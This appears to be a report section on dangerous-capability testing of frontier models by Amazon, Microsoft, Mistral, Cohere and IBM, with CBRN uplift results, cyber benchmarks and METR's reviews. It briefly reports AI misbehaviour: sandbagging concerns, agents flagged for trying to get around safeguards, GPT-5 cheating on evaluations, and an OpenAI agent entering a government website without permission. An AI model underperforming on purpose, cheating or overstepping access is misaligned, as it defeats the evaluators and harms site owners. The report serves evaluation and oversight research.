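Governments have their own reasons for choosing which models to test. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A government would want to use that knowledge first on the models that could change the threat most, or on a rival country's models.

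The American record fits this pattern. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month it came out. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at its release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which it describes as leading American AI laboratories. These add to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

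Microsoft is one of the five companies with agreements, so the American government is interested in at least one of the five developers in this report. The agreement makes a test of Microsoft's own models more likely, but it does not show that one has taken place. Amazon and IBM are also American, but neither has an agreement. Mistral and Cohere come from countries allied with the United States and have no clear lead over American models, so they fit neither of the patterns in CAISI's choices. The national security framing is on record, but it is again an inference that these developers are left out because of it.

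Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how governments choose which models to test. The UK AI Security Institute says it can't release all of its results because they often contain sensitive material. It might withhold a dangerous result for a mid-tier model for that reason.

### Demand for the results

METR prefers measurements that feed into risk assessments, which implies that it matters whether anyone will use the results. The leading companies are obvious users. METR advised OpenAI on its risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, and could judge GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. Outside testing would be more useful to Mistral or IBM if those companies, or their customers and regulators, made decisions that depended on the results.

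There is some demand for outside testing. The Future of Life Institute credits companies for it in its safety index, so Mistral could improve its grade by arranging some. But a better grade is a small incentive, and the index doesn't require anyone to run a test. METR's early statement on its role put more weight on governments, and the first factor it listed was whether they would require companies to give testers access. METR now also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract creates some demand for METR's expertise but doesn't commit it to testing any particular model.

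Low demand is the hardest explanation to document, since companies and customers rarely announce that they didn't ask for a test. But it explains, as the others don't, why open-weight models from well-known companies can stay untested even though METR needs neither permission nor special access to test them. Microsoft's MAI models may provide a check on this explanation. If they catch up with OpenAI's models and still don't appear in any independent test series, trailing OpenAI can no longer explain their absence.

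## What did Amazon's own tests find, and what did outside reviewers add?

Amazon tested Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite for dangerous capabilities and concluded that neither crossed any of the three thresholds in its safety framework. Its detailed reports on the two models, published in July 2025 and January 2026, make it the best documented of the five developers. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that assesses CBRN risks, ran studies with experts and non-experts. Another outside organisation, METR, read the records of Amazon's own tests of AI research. Both organisations' findings were narrower than Amazon's summaries suggest. Nemesys also found a problem with radiological weapons that led Amazon to add safeguards.

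### The three thresholds

Amazon released its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can provide "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The instruction must also help materially more than public research and tools such as internet search.

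A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker enough extra help to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Such an attacker might have an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. The threshold for AI research is much higher, because the model would have to replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose a severe risk.

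Each threshold combines several conditions, and a model must meet all of them to reach it. A model that could give expert-level help with producing a pathogen but not with deploying it would fall short. So would a model that did half of a research team's work.

Amazon can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it promises to wait until the model has suitable safeguards, which its senior leaders must approve. Testing starts with a "maximal capability evaluation", which measures the most that the model can do, followed by a safeguards evaluation, which checks whether the protections are adequate. METR gave Amazon feedback on the framework while the company was developing it, but Amazon set the thresholds that METR later applied.

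### Scores on standard tests

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier with the older Nova Pro. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of the tests on Nova 2 Lite and added the Virology Capabilities Test. Amazon's staff ran all the tests, so the scores may not match what an independent tester would get.

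| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 10% or 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each describing a laboratory procedure that contains an error and asking for the correction. In BioLP-Bench, models also have to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, but they write their own answers, which another AI model grades. Nova Premier improved on Nova Pro by 13 or 14 percentage points on these two tests and by only 2 or 3 points on WMDP's questions about facts. The larger gains were therefore in practical knowledge, which a novice is more likely to lack.

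Nova 2 Lite did about as well as Premier in biology. The one-point difference on ProtocolQA is a single question. Amazon sold Nova 2 Lite as the cheap model in its range, at a seventh of Premier's price, so this level of biological knowledge became much cheaper within a year.

Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite both scored above the expert average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test had been public since April 2025, but the July report on Premier doesn't include it. Premier's score became public only in January 2026, as a comparison in the report on Nova 2 Lite.

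### Nova Premier's answers on biology

Nemesys gave Nova Premier 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. It left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three experts scored each response from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Experts also marked the prompts that a model definitely should not answer.

Nova Premier refused 17% of the 120 prompts outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked for refusal. Krishna and colleagues give a failure rate of 61% without saying what total they used. The total is probably the number of prompts marked for refusal, which would be about 72, since 44 is 61% of 72. It can't be the 78 direct answers, because 44 is only 56% of those.

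The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk, where lower is safer. So the model was usually right but often left something out, which could matter a great deal to a novice who didn't know a step was missing.

No comparison group tried to answer the same questions with a search engine, so this was not an uplift study. It couldn't establish whether Nova Premier gave material uplift over public tools, as the CBRN threshold requires. Nemesys concluded from what it called a limited exploratory analysis that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to breach the threshold for biological threats.

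In the same report's introduction, Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agree Nova Premier "remains safe for public release" with its current safeguards. Both statements can be true, since a model with one necessary ability may still be below the threshold. But the summary goes further than Nemesys's reported conclusion, which concerns what the model can do in biology and doesn't mention release. None of the firm's 120 prompts covered chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

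The reference to current safeguards is also a problem, because the model had just answered 44 prompts that experts wanted it to refuse. Amazon's service adds content filters to the model's own refusals, but the report doesn't state whether these filters were on during the Nemesys test. Customers might have been refused more often than the experts were if the filters were off, but if they were on, the test exposed a serious weakness in the safeguards that the summary relies on.

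Later documents give the more reassuring version. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the conclusion that Nova Premier was below the critical CBRN threshold. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) calls the work by Nemesys and METR "independent verification". That description fits the Nemesys study better than METR's review, because Nemesys chose the prompts for its own test while METR relied on Amazon's.

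### The radiological finding

Nemesys ran a much larger study of Nova 2 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. According to Krishna and colleagues, it concluded that the model was below the overall CBRN threshold but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics. The report gives no scores from the study.

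Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, probably provide the missing detail. The paper, from Amazon and Nemesys, describes a test of an unnamed, unreleased reasoning model, in which uplift again appeared only for radiological weapons. Its count of 527 participants doesn't match, however, so Gupta and colleagues may have left some people out of the analysis, or the model may have been another member of the Nova 2 family.

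Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Each received a scenario and wrote an attack plan, but nobody carried out any part of a plan. One group spent six hours planning with an ordinary search engine, and a second used the AI model from the start. A third planned without the model, then returned for four hours to revise its plans with it. Comparing the groups gave two measures of uplift, one for creating a plan and one for improving an existing plan.

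Technical and operational experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. For a difference to count as material uplift, it had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It also had to meet a minimum size:

(average with the model) − (average without it) ≥ 0.1 × (range of the scale)

The rule required both conditions to hold for creating plans and for revising them. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the minimum is 10 percentage points. This minimum helps avoid treating small differences as important, but it can also miss large relative increases in rare outcomes. For example, if a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 2% to 8%, the risk would quadruple, but the change would be too small to count on that measure. Another measure, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan, could still reach the minimum.

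The table shows the main results. The experts judged how often the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They also estimated each plan's chance of success, and Gupta and colleagues compared those estimates with the record of real plots.

| Domain | Instruction at expert level | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) | Material uplift |
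|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

In the nuclear scenario, "delivery" meant smuggling stolen material, so the study didn't test whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

In chemistry, the model often gave expert-level instruction but no material uplift. A test of answer quality alone would not have shown the lack of uplift. The biological result is more reassuring than the earlier finding on Nova Premier because the study compared people with and without the model and found no material uplift.

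The estimated chances of success are harder to interpret. They are for plans made with the model and don't subtract what people achieved without it, so a high figure may partly reflect the scenario. The thresholds also rest on few cases. The 7% threshold for radiological delivery comes from 3 successes in 42 known plots, and none of the 42 caused 100 casualties. Gupta and colleagues based the 2% threshold for mass casualties on a single case with 50 casualties.

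Under the paper's rule, a model provides uplift when it exceeds all the capability criteria in a properly designed study. The radiological results exceeded them all, but a summary in the appendix describes the overall outcome as below the threshold, much as the January report does for Nova 2 Lite. Neither the summary nor the report explains how results from four domains combine into an overall verdict. Amazon's framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological one, so low scores in the other three domains shouldn't cancel a high score in this one.

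Amazon could reasonably reply that the study's criteria are easier to meet than the threshold in its own framework. The framework requires a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon "reliably", and a 23% estimate for an untested plan is not reliable success. But Gupta and colleagues designed their criteria to measure the requirements in such frameworks, including reliability. If Amazon thinks that exceeding all the criteria is not enough, readers need to know what result would meet its threshold.

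In the conclusion of the January report, Krishna and colleagues write that outside audits confirmed that Nova 2 Lite "does not enable material uplift for weaponization". But a few pages earlier, they report that the audits found no uplift in three domains and meaningful uplift in the fourth. The conclusion makes sense only for the model with its new safeguards, and the report includes no test of that version.

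Gupta and colleagues mention a retest after Amazon added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content moderation. The model then no longer exceeded the criteria. They give no figures from the retest and don't say how many people took part. They say Amazon made the changes before broader deployment. If the model was Nova 2 Lite, that presumably means before its general release on December 2, 2025, but neither paper gives a date for the study.

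This is still the clearest example of outside testing changing what Amazon did. WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and the other biology and chemistry benchmarks could not have revealed the problem, because none of them focuses on radiological weapons.

### Cyber tests without a named outside reviewer

Neither report names an outside organisation that reviewed Amazon's cyber results. Nemesys covered CBRN weapons and METR covered AI research, so Amazon's claim that external reviewers found the models safe has the least support on cyber risks.

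Nova Premier solved one of Cybench's 40 tasks without guidance and three with it. Guidance means breaking a task into smaller questions that lead towards the answer. Nova 2 Lite solved four tasks unguided and six guided. Amazon describes the rise from three guided tasks to six as a 7.5% uplift, but it is a rise of 7.5 percentage points and a doubling of the number of tasks solved. Most of the improvement was on easy tasks.

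The individual attempts show why Nova Premier's low score is hard to interpret. The model easily recovered the hidden text from a compressed program. In another task, it worked out how to get around restrictions in Python software, but Amazon's content filters stopped it before it could write the attack. It outlined sound approaches to several cryptography problems but didn't finish them. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training likely caused this, not a gap in technical knowledge.

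That explanation weakens the result as evidence of low capability. If filters and refusals lowered the score, someone who got around them might have a more useful tool. The model might equally have failed because it couldn't carry out the plans it described, which is common. Amazon could have distinguished between the two explanations by running the tests with the filters off and a version of the model without refusal training. Its framework appears to call for something similar, because a maximal capability evaluation should find the limits of what a model can do before anyone judges the safeguards.

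Amazon's security staff also tested Nova Premier by hand, trying to get it to write malware that security software wouldn't detect and to find serious flaws in old versions of open-source programs. Krishna and colleagues report that when requests became advanced, the model deflected them or the filters stepped in. They don't give the number of attempts or successes, so outsiders can't judge how hard the staff tried.

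The manual tests of Nova 2 Lite were more realistic. Amazon connected the model to a machine with standard hacking tools and gave it private challenges from Hack The Box, a commercial service that provides networks for security practice. Using private challenges reduced the chance that the model had seen solutions in its training data. Testers first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it failed, and finally worked alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report only a marginal improvement, in cloud security tests, and conclude that the model would not enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit new, high-value vulnerabilities.

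Elsewhere in the same report, Amazon describes the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to do this. That is harder to meet than the threshold in Amazon's framework, which refers to a moderately skilled attacker, who needs less help. The final verdict uses the framework's wording, but the difference shows how easily a threshold can shift when the company that sets it also runs the test and writes the report.

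### What METR did

METR judged only whether the models crossed Amazon's threshold for automated AI research. For Nova Premier, it read full transcripts of the model's attempts at six RE-Bench tasks. It also examined logs from simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal. Amazon ran both sets of tests and sent METR the records it considered representative.

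METR rescored the RE-Bench submissions by hand after removing problems caused by the scaffold, and found that every solution either didn't work or performed much worse than the reference solution. Amazon's description is more generous. In a task that involved repairing a damaged language model, the model's submission crashed when the scoring program ran it, and Krishna and colleagues write that the model "prioritized rapid iteration over exhaustive debugging".

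In the simulations, other AI models checked each agent for behaviour such as unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards. They flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents over 100 rounds, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro. METR searched the logs for early signs of sabotage, deception or cheating to obtain a reward, and found none. Nova Premier may have drawn more flags because it is more active, as Amazon suggests, or because the judging models flagged harmless behaviour, but the report has no breakdown that would show which explanation is right.

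METR concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold and that modest improvements in prompting or tuning were unlikely to change this. It noted that content filters had been running during the simulations and recommended repeating some with the filters off. The concern was sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. A filter that interrupts the model can make it look weak in the same way. The report on Nova 2 Lite doesn't mention whether Amazon repeated the tests.

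Amazon published METR's full statement on Nova 2 Lite. METR wrote that it based its view primarily on RE-Bench transcripts and standard benchmark scores supplied by Amazon. Amazon also provided information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, and gave an upper limit on how long it had used the model internally before release. That limit matters because a company could use a model to speed up its own research long before the public gets access.

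METR said the additional information increased its confidence that Amazon's results did not "severely underestimate" the current risks from automated AI research. That statement allows for a moderate underestimate, and it does not cover biological weapons, cyberattacks or whether the model was safe to release.

### What METR's reviews could detect

A full transcript lets a reviewer see whether a tool broke, the model refused or gave up early, or the automatic score was wrong, any of which can make a model look weaker than it is. METR found no sign that refusals were hiding Nova Premier's research ability on RE-Bench.

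But a transcript can't show what the model would have done with more attempts or a better scaffold, which made a significant difference for DeepSeek-V3. This barely weakens METR's conclusion, because the threshold is so high. A model whose code crashes on a task meant to take a human expert eight hours is far from able to replace a whole research organisation. Better elicitation might have produced some working solutions, but those wouldn't have been enough to change the conclusion.

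For the same reason, readers can learn little from the conclusion about how Amazon's models compare with others. GPT-5 couldn't fully automate AI research either, so a time horizon for the two Nova models would have been more informative.

METR went further with GPT-5, which it tested itself. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning. This review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Amazon's information on elicitation served a similar purpose for Nova 2 Lite, but METR had no measurements of its own to check that information.

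### Nova 2 Pro and later models

The most detailed results for the Nova 2 family cover Nova 2 Lite, one of its weaker models. On Terminal-Bench 1.0, a test of command-line work, Lite scored 32.5% and Nova 2 Pro scored 41.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Lite scored 64.5% and Pro scored 70.0% with Amazon's own scaffold.

In its December 2025 technical report on the Nova 2 family, Amazon says it tested Lite, Pro and Omni (which also generates images) against all three thresholds. Outside assessors took part in the tests of Lite and Pro. Amazon concluded that the models were below every threshold but gave no WMDP, Cybench or RE-Bench scores. It said its CBRN assessments were continuing, and it did not mention a radiological problem.

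According to Amazon's technical report, METR concluded that "Nova 2" doesn't meet the threshold for automated AI research. METR's own published statement covers only Nova 2 Lite. METR may well have reached the same conclusion about Pro, but Amazon's report is the only evidence of it.

In January 2026, Amazon said it would publish safety reports on further Nova models as they became generally available. It does not appear to have published a separate report on Nova 2 Pro since then. That model was still in preview when Amazon announced it, so the promise may never have applied to it.

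The Nova results can't show what Ergo, which replaced the line, can do, and they offer limited reassurance about its safeguards. Much of Amazon's response to the radiological finding consisted of filters and monitoring on a service it controls. Ergo's weights are public, so anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out both. If Ergo has a similar radiological capability, the only remaining safeguard against misuse is its training, which users can also change.

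## What have Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and IBM disclosed?

Microsoft has published the fullest framework for severe risks of the four companies. Cohere's framework deals mainly with problems that business customers face. Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, and METR's December 2025 index of such policies does not list IBM. Mistral published the clearest dangerous capability figures, which it used to promote its latest model to security teams.

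### Frameworks in METR's index

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks and records which of nine elements each contains. The table shows its findings for Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere.

| Element | Amazon | Microsoft | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
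| Safeguards at deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | No |
| Full elicitation in tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process for updating the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These entries describe what the companies promise. A company could have all nine elements without ever publishing a test result, or it could run careful tests without having a framework.

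Mistral and IBM are not among the twelve companies in METR's index, although both promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. The index covers only documents that METR counts as frontier safety policies, so a company outside it may still have other rules on AI risk.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, which it treats as early signs of dangerous abilities. Only a model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment in the three risk areas.

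The deeper assessment rates a model as low, medium, high or critical in each area. For CBRN weapons, METR quotes the levels in full. In shortened form, they are:

| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Does not respond to questions about developing and delivering weapons, or gives only public information |
| Medium | Gives an expert with a doctorate some help in developing a known threat |
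| High | Gives such an expert meaningful uplift with a novel threat, or gives a person with, for example, a science education meaningful uplift with a known one |
| Critical | Gives an expert meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one significantly easier for a low-skilled person |

This scale is more detailed than Amazon's single CBRN threshold, and the two could lead to different verdicts on the same evidence. The radiological uplift that Amazon and Nemesys found could plausibly count as high on Microsoft's scale, although they described the overall outcome as below Amazon's threshold. Microsoft could also argue for a lower rating, because the participants only wrote plans.

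The definition of "low" mixes capability with safeguards, so a model that knows a great deal about weapons but refuses to discuss them would meet it. That would be a serious flaw for an open-weight model such as Phi, because users can train the refusals away. Microsoft's commitment to full elicitation should prevent such a model from being rated "low" if its testers use a version that doesn't refuse.

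The first stage may explain why a Phi model would have no dangerous capability results. Phi-4 was small and behind the leading models when it came out, so it may never have qualified for the deeper assessment. The safety section of Microsoft's Phi-4 technical report concentrates on harmful content and attempts to get around the model's refusals, both of which measure safeguards. The report calls the red team independent, but the team belongs to Microsoft.

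MAI-Base-2, by contrast, should qualify for the deeper assessment if, as Mustafa Suleyman told staff, it outperforms the pretrained model underneath GPT-5.6 Sol. The most useful disclosure would be its rating in each of the three areas, with the supporting evidence. It is unclear whether Microsoft has published those ratings for MAI-Base-2 or for MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a security model for which the cyber rating matters most. A specialised model like MAI Cyber 2 Flash could also test the framework's design, since it might be strong at finding vulnerabilities without scoring unusually well on general benchmarks.

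Microsoft can have its models tested externally for national security risks under its agreement with CAISI, regardless of what it publishes.

### Cohere

According to METR, Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework covers two groups of risks. These are malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful output, such as insecure code or answers that lead to illegal discrimination. The framework sets no capability thresholds, so no test result would automatically require Cohere to add safeguards or stop a release.

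Cohere defends this choice in its framework. It sells to businesses, and it prioritizes the harms most likely to occur when a business uses its models. It also argues that research on catastrophic capabilities is immature. It says studies of biological risk examine access to information but neglect the other steps that lead to an attack, and don't systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

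Independent research supports part of this argument. For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that the tests largely missed hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which skeptics regard as major obstacles to making a weapon. But they concluded that the risk was hard to rule out, which is a reason for better tests.

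Cohere's point about comparison with the internet has also weakened since it published the framework in early 2025. The uplift study by Amazon and Nemesys made that comparison, and Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which beginners did laboratory work with either language models or only the internet, according to the Future of Life Institute. These studies are expensive, so Cohere could reasonably leave them to larger companies.

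Question sets cost much less. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on one is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, though a high score is ambiguous. If Cohere believes its models are too weak to matter, a low score on the Virology Capabilities Test would be useful evidence, provided the testers elicited the model's abilities well.

The technical report on Command A, the predecessor of Command A+, follows the framework's priorities. Its safety tests measure how the model handles unsafe requests, whether it refuses harmless ones, and whether it treats demographic groups fairly when screening job applicants. These tests suit a company that sells to employers, but they don't measure whether the model could help someone develop a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. It is unclear whether Cohere has published dangerous capability scores for Command A+. An outside test is still most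 likely to come through Cohere's agreement with the UK government.

### IBM

IBM's public documents on Granite deal mostly with reliability and harmful content. The Granite 4.0 model card gives scores on SALAD-Bench and AttaQ, two collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Like BioTIER, both test safeguards rather than dangerous capability. IBM also publishes Granite Guardian, a separate family of models that check prompts and answers for problems such as violence, bias and attempts to get around refusals.

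When IBM released Granite 4.0, it announced that the model family had received certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate covers IBM's processes, such as how it assesses and documents risks, and an auditor can grant it without measuring whether a model can design a pathogen. IBM also set up a programme with the security company HackerOne that pays outside researchers up to $100,000 for finding flaws in Granite. The programme could reveal ways around the safeguards, but it would not produce a score that readers could compare across models.

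IBM has acknowledged the risk of severe misuse in general terms. Its AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of AI risks, has an entry on "dangerous use" that gives planning biological attacks as an example. The entry does not commit IBM to any test or threshold.

IBM's position is that regulation should govern particular uses of AI and not the technology itself, as IBM executive Christina Montgomery told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. This makes sense for a bank or hospital that uses Granite, because the harm depends largely on what the customer does with it. It works less well for severe misuse of an open-weight model, because the person misusing it may not be anyone's customer and IBM may never know who downloaded it.

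### Mistral before Large 4

The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral a failing grade in its summer 2026 index but didn't grade Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere or IBM. It selected companies by their position on the Arena leaderboard, where users compare models' answers, and by their continued investment in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was the only European company among the nine graded, so geography probably helped it qualify. Its grade therefore doesn't mean that it discloses less than IBM or Cohere.

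Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It ranked ninth, behind DeepSeek with 0.47 and xAI with 0.65. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66. Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence the institute had gathered up to June 3, 2026.

The risk assessment sheet listed five areas of dangerous capability testing: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. The entry for Mistral Large 3 was "Not Mentioned" in all five. The institute also found no description of elicitation (how testers drew out the model's full capabilities), no outside testing before release and no reward programme for people who report safety flaws.

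All nine companies share some of these gaps. The sheet records no independent review of safety tests for any of them, and none had run an uplift trial on the model being assessed. The companies differ much more on dangerous capability tests. Even xAI, which also failed overall, had published results on WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench for Grok 4.1.

The institute sent each company a survey of 35 questions in April 2026. Five replied, but Mistral did not. Not replying can lower a company's grade because responding is one of the index's 37 indicators and because the answers could have filled gaps in the public record. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which it might reject for reasons unrelated to its testing. The risk assessment sheet is therefore better evidence about Mistral's disclosure than the overall grade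 is.

The sheet also fits a June 2025 review by Ho and Berg, which looked for any biological test that a developer had described in at least a line or two. Anthropic had reported ten for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information on whether they had run any. The review did not cover Microsoft, Cohere or IBM. xAI had published biological results by November 2025, but the institute still found none from Mistral in June 2026.

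Outsiders have tested the safeguards on older Mistral models, with mixed results. Euronews (2025) reported that the security company Enkrypt AI found two Pixtral models 18 to 40 times more likely than competing models to produce dangerous CBRN information. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested Mistral Large 24.11 with a filter on its answers. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* reports a rating of "Very Good", the second-highest of five, on a safety benchmark in French.

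Mistral's legal website offers a documentation file for Large 3, which the company classes as a "General Purpose AI Model". The label doesn't mention EU law's stricter category for models with systemic risk. If Mistral's classification is right, the heavier safety duties don't apply to Large 3, which would partly explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework.

### Mistral Large 4

With Large 4, Mistral began publishing numbers that other companies would put in a safety report. In its October 6 announcement, Mistral says the model solved 93% of Cybench, or about 37 of the 40 tasks. In Amazon's tests, Nova 2 Lite solved four of the tasks without guidance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a 35-task subset, according to the Future of Life Institute. The three companies used different setups, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between Large 4 and Nova 2 Lite is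 too large to dismiss.

Mistral presents the score as a selling point. It also reports that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires a model to reproduce and then patch a real software vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The result shows that Large 4 can do the task and doesn't refuse it, but not that it is more capable than those two models.

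Outsiders had a larger role in testing this model than in testing Large 3. Mistral says that partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities before the weights were released. This makes it less likely that filters hid the model's abilities, which may have happened in Amazon's tests of Nova Premier. If the authorities' results became public, they would be more informative than Mistral's benchmark scores.

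Mistral kept training Large 4 during the testing period, which raised its coding and cyber defence scores, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral also tightened the limits on potentially dangerous actions when it released the weights, according to *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026). The public version may therefore be more capable and more restricted than the one the first testers saw.

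LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's revised tests support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but show weaknesses in programming. It adds that the release of the weights revealed little about Mistral Large 4's strengths and faults. Orange Cyberdefense, the security business of the French telecoms group Orange, intends to test the model in depth.

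### Mistral's case for openness

Mistral's main argument for open weights is that they help defenders. A security team often has to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it, and a closed model may refuse to help. Mistral also argues that losing access to a model during an attack can be a security risk. It points out that attackers already get around the safeguards on closed models, so refusals can hinder defenders more than attackers. When it released Large 3, Mistral (2025) argued more broadly that open models empower developers and put AI in people's hands.

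The near-zero scores of the leading closed models show that the harm to defenders is real. But the argument covers cybersecurity, where the same skill can repair a system or break into it. It offers much less support for releasing a model that could help with a biological weapon, since few users need that help for defence. It also leaves open what test result would persuade Mistral to keep a model's weights private. With a framework that set thresholds, Mistral would decide this in advance, which matters because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

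Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, openly criticises his American rivals on frontier risk, and Mistral has no plans to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports his view that the US safety debate has hidden the negligence of some competitors. Mensch made the comment a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for failing its safety standards, and in the same month that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission.

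The Future of Life Institute calls Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about frontier risk, but Mensch accepts that AI agents with many tools can do unexpected things. He proposes containing the agents, and Mistral supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring them. This is a reasonable way to manage accidents inside a company, but it does nothing about someone who downloads the model to misuse it and has no reason to install the monitoring.

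### Missing tests or missing disclosure?

A blank entry can mean that a company ran no tests, or that it ran them and kept the results private. In the Future of Life Institute's sheet on outside testing, the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey and said that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. For Mistral, the sheet lists only "No public mention", which doesn't show whether any outside tests took place.

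How much a company's silence reveals depends on how readily it publishes. If q is the chance that a company ran a test, and p is the chance that it would publish the result, then

P(tested, given silence) = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + 1 − q)

Suppose that q, the initial estimate of the chance that a company ran a test, is 50%. If the company publishes no result, that chance falls to 23% for a company that publishes 70% of its tests, but only to 44% for one that publishes 20%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why silence from a secretive company is weak evidence that it didn't run a test.

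Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, which the company says it does not discuss. However, Mistral readily publishes favourable results, including its Cybench score and the refusal rate for malicious cyber requests. A reassuring biological result would be useful publicity for a company with a failing safety grade, so the fact that Mistral has published none makes it somewhat more likely that it either ran no thorough biological tests or got results it preferred not to advertise.

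Regulators may know more than the public. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists IBM, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed the EU's voluntary code for AI developers. Under the code's safety rules, companies give their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office by the time they release a model, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Those rules apply only to models with systemic risk, so a signature doesn't prove that a report exists. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents and run its own tests, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

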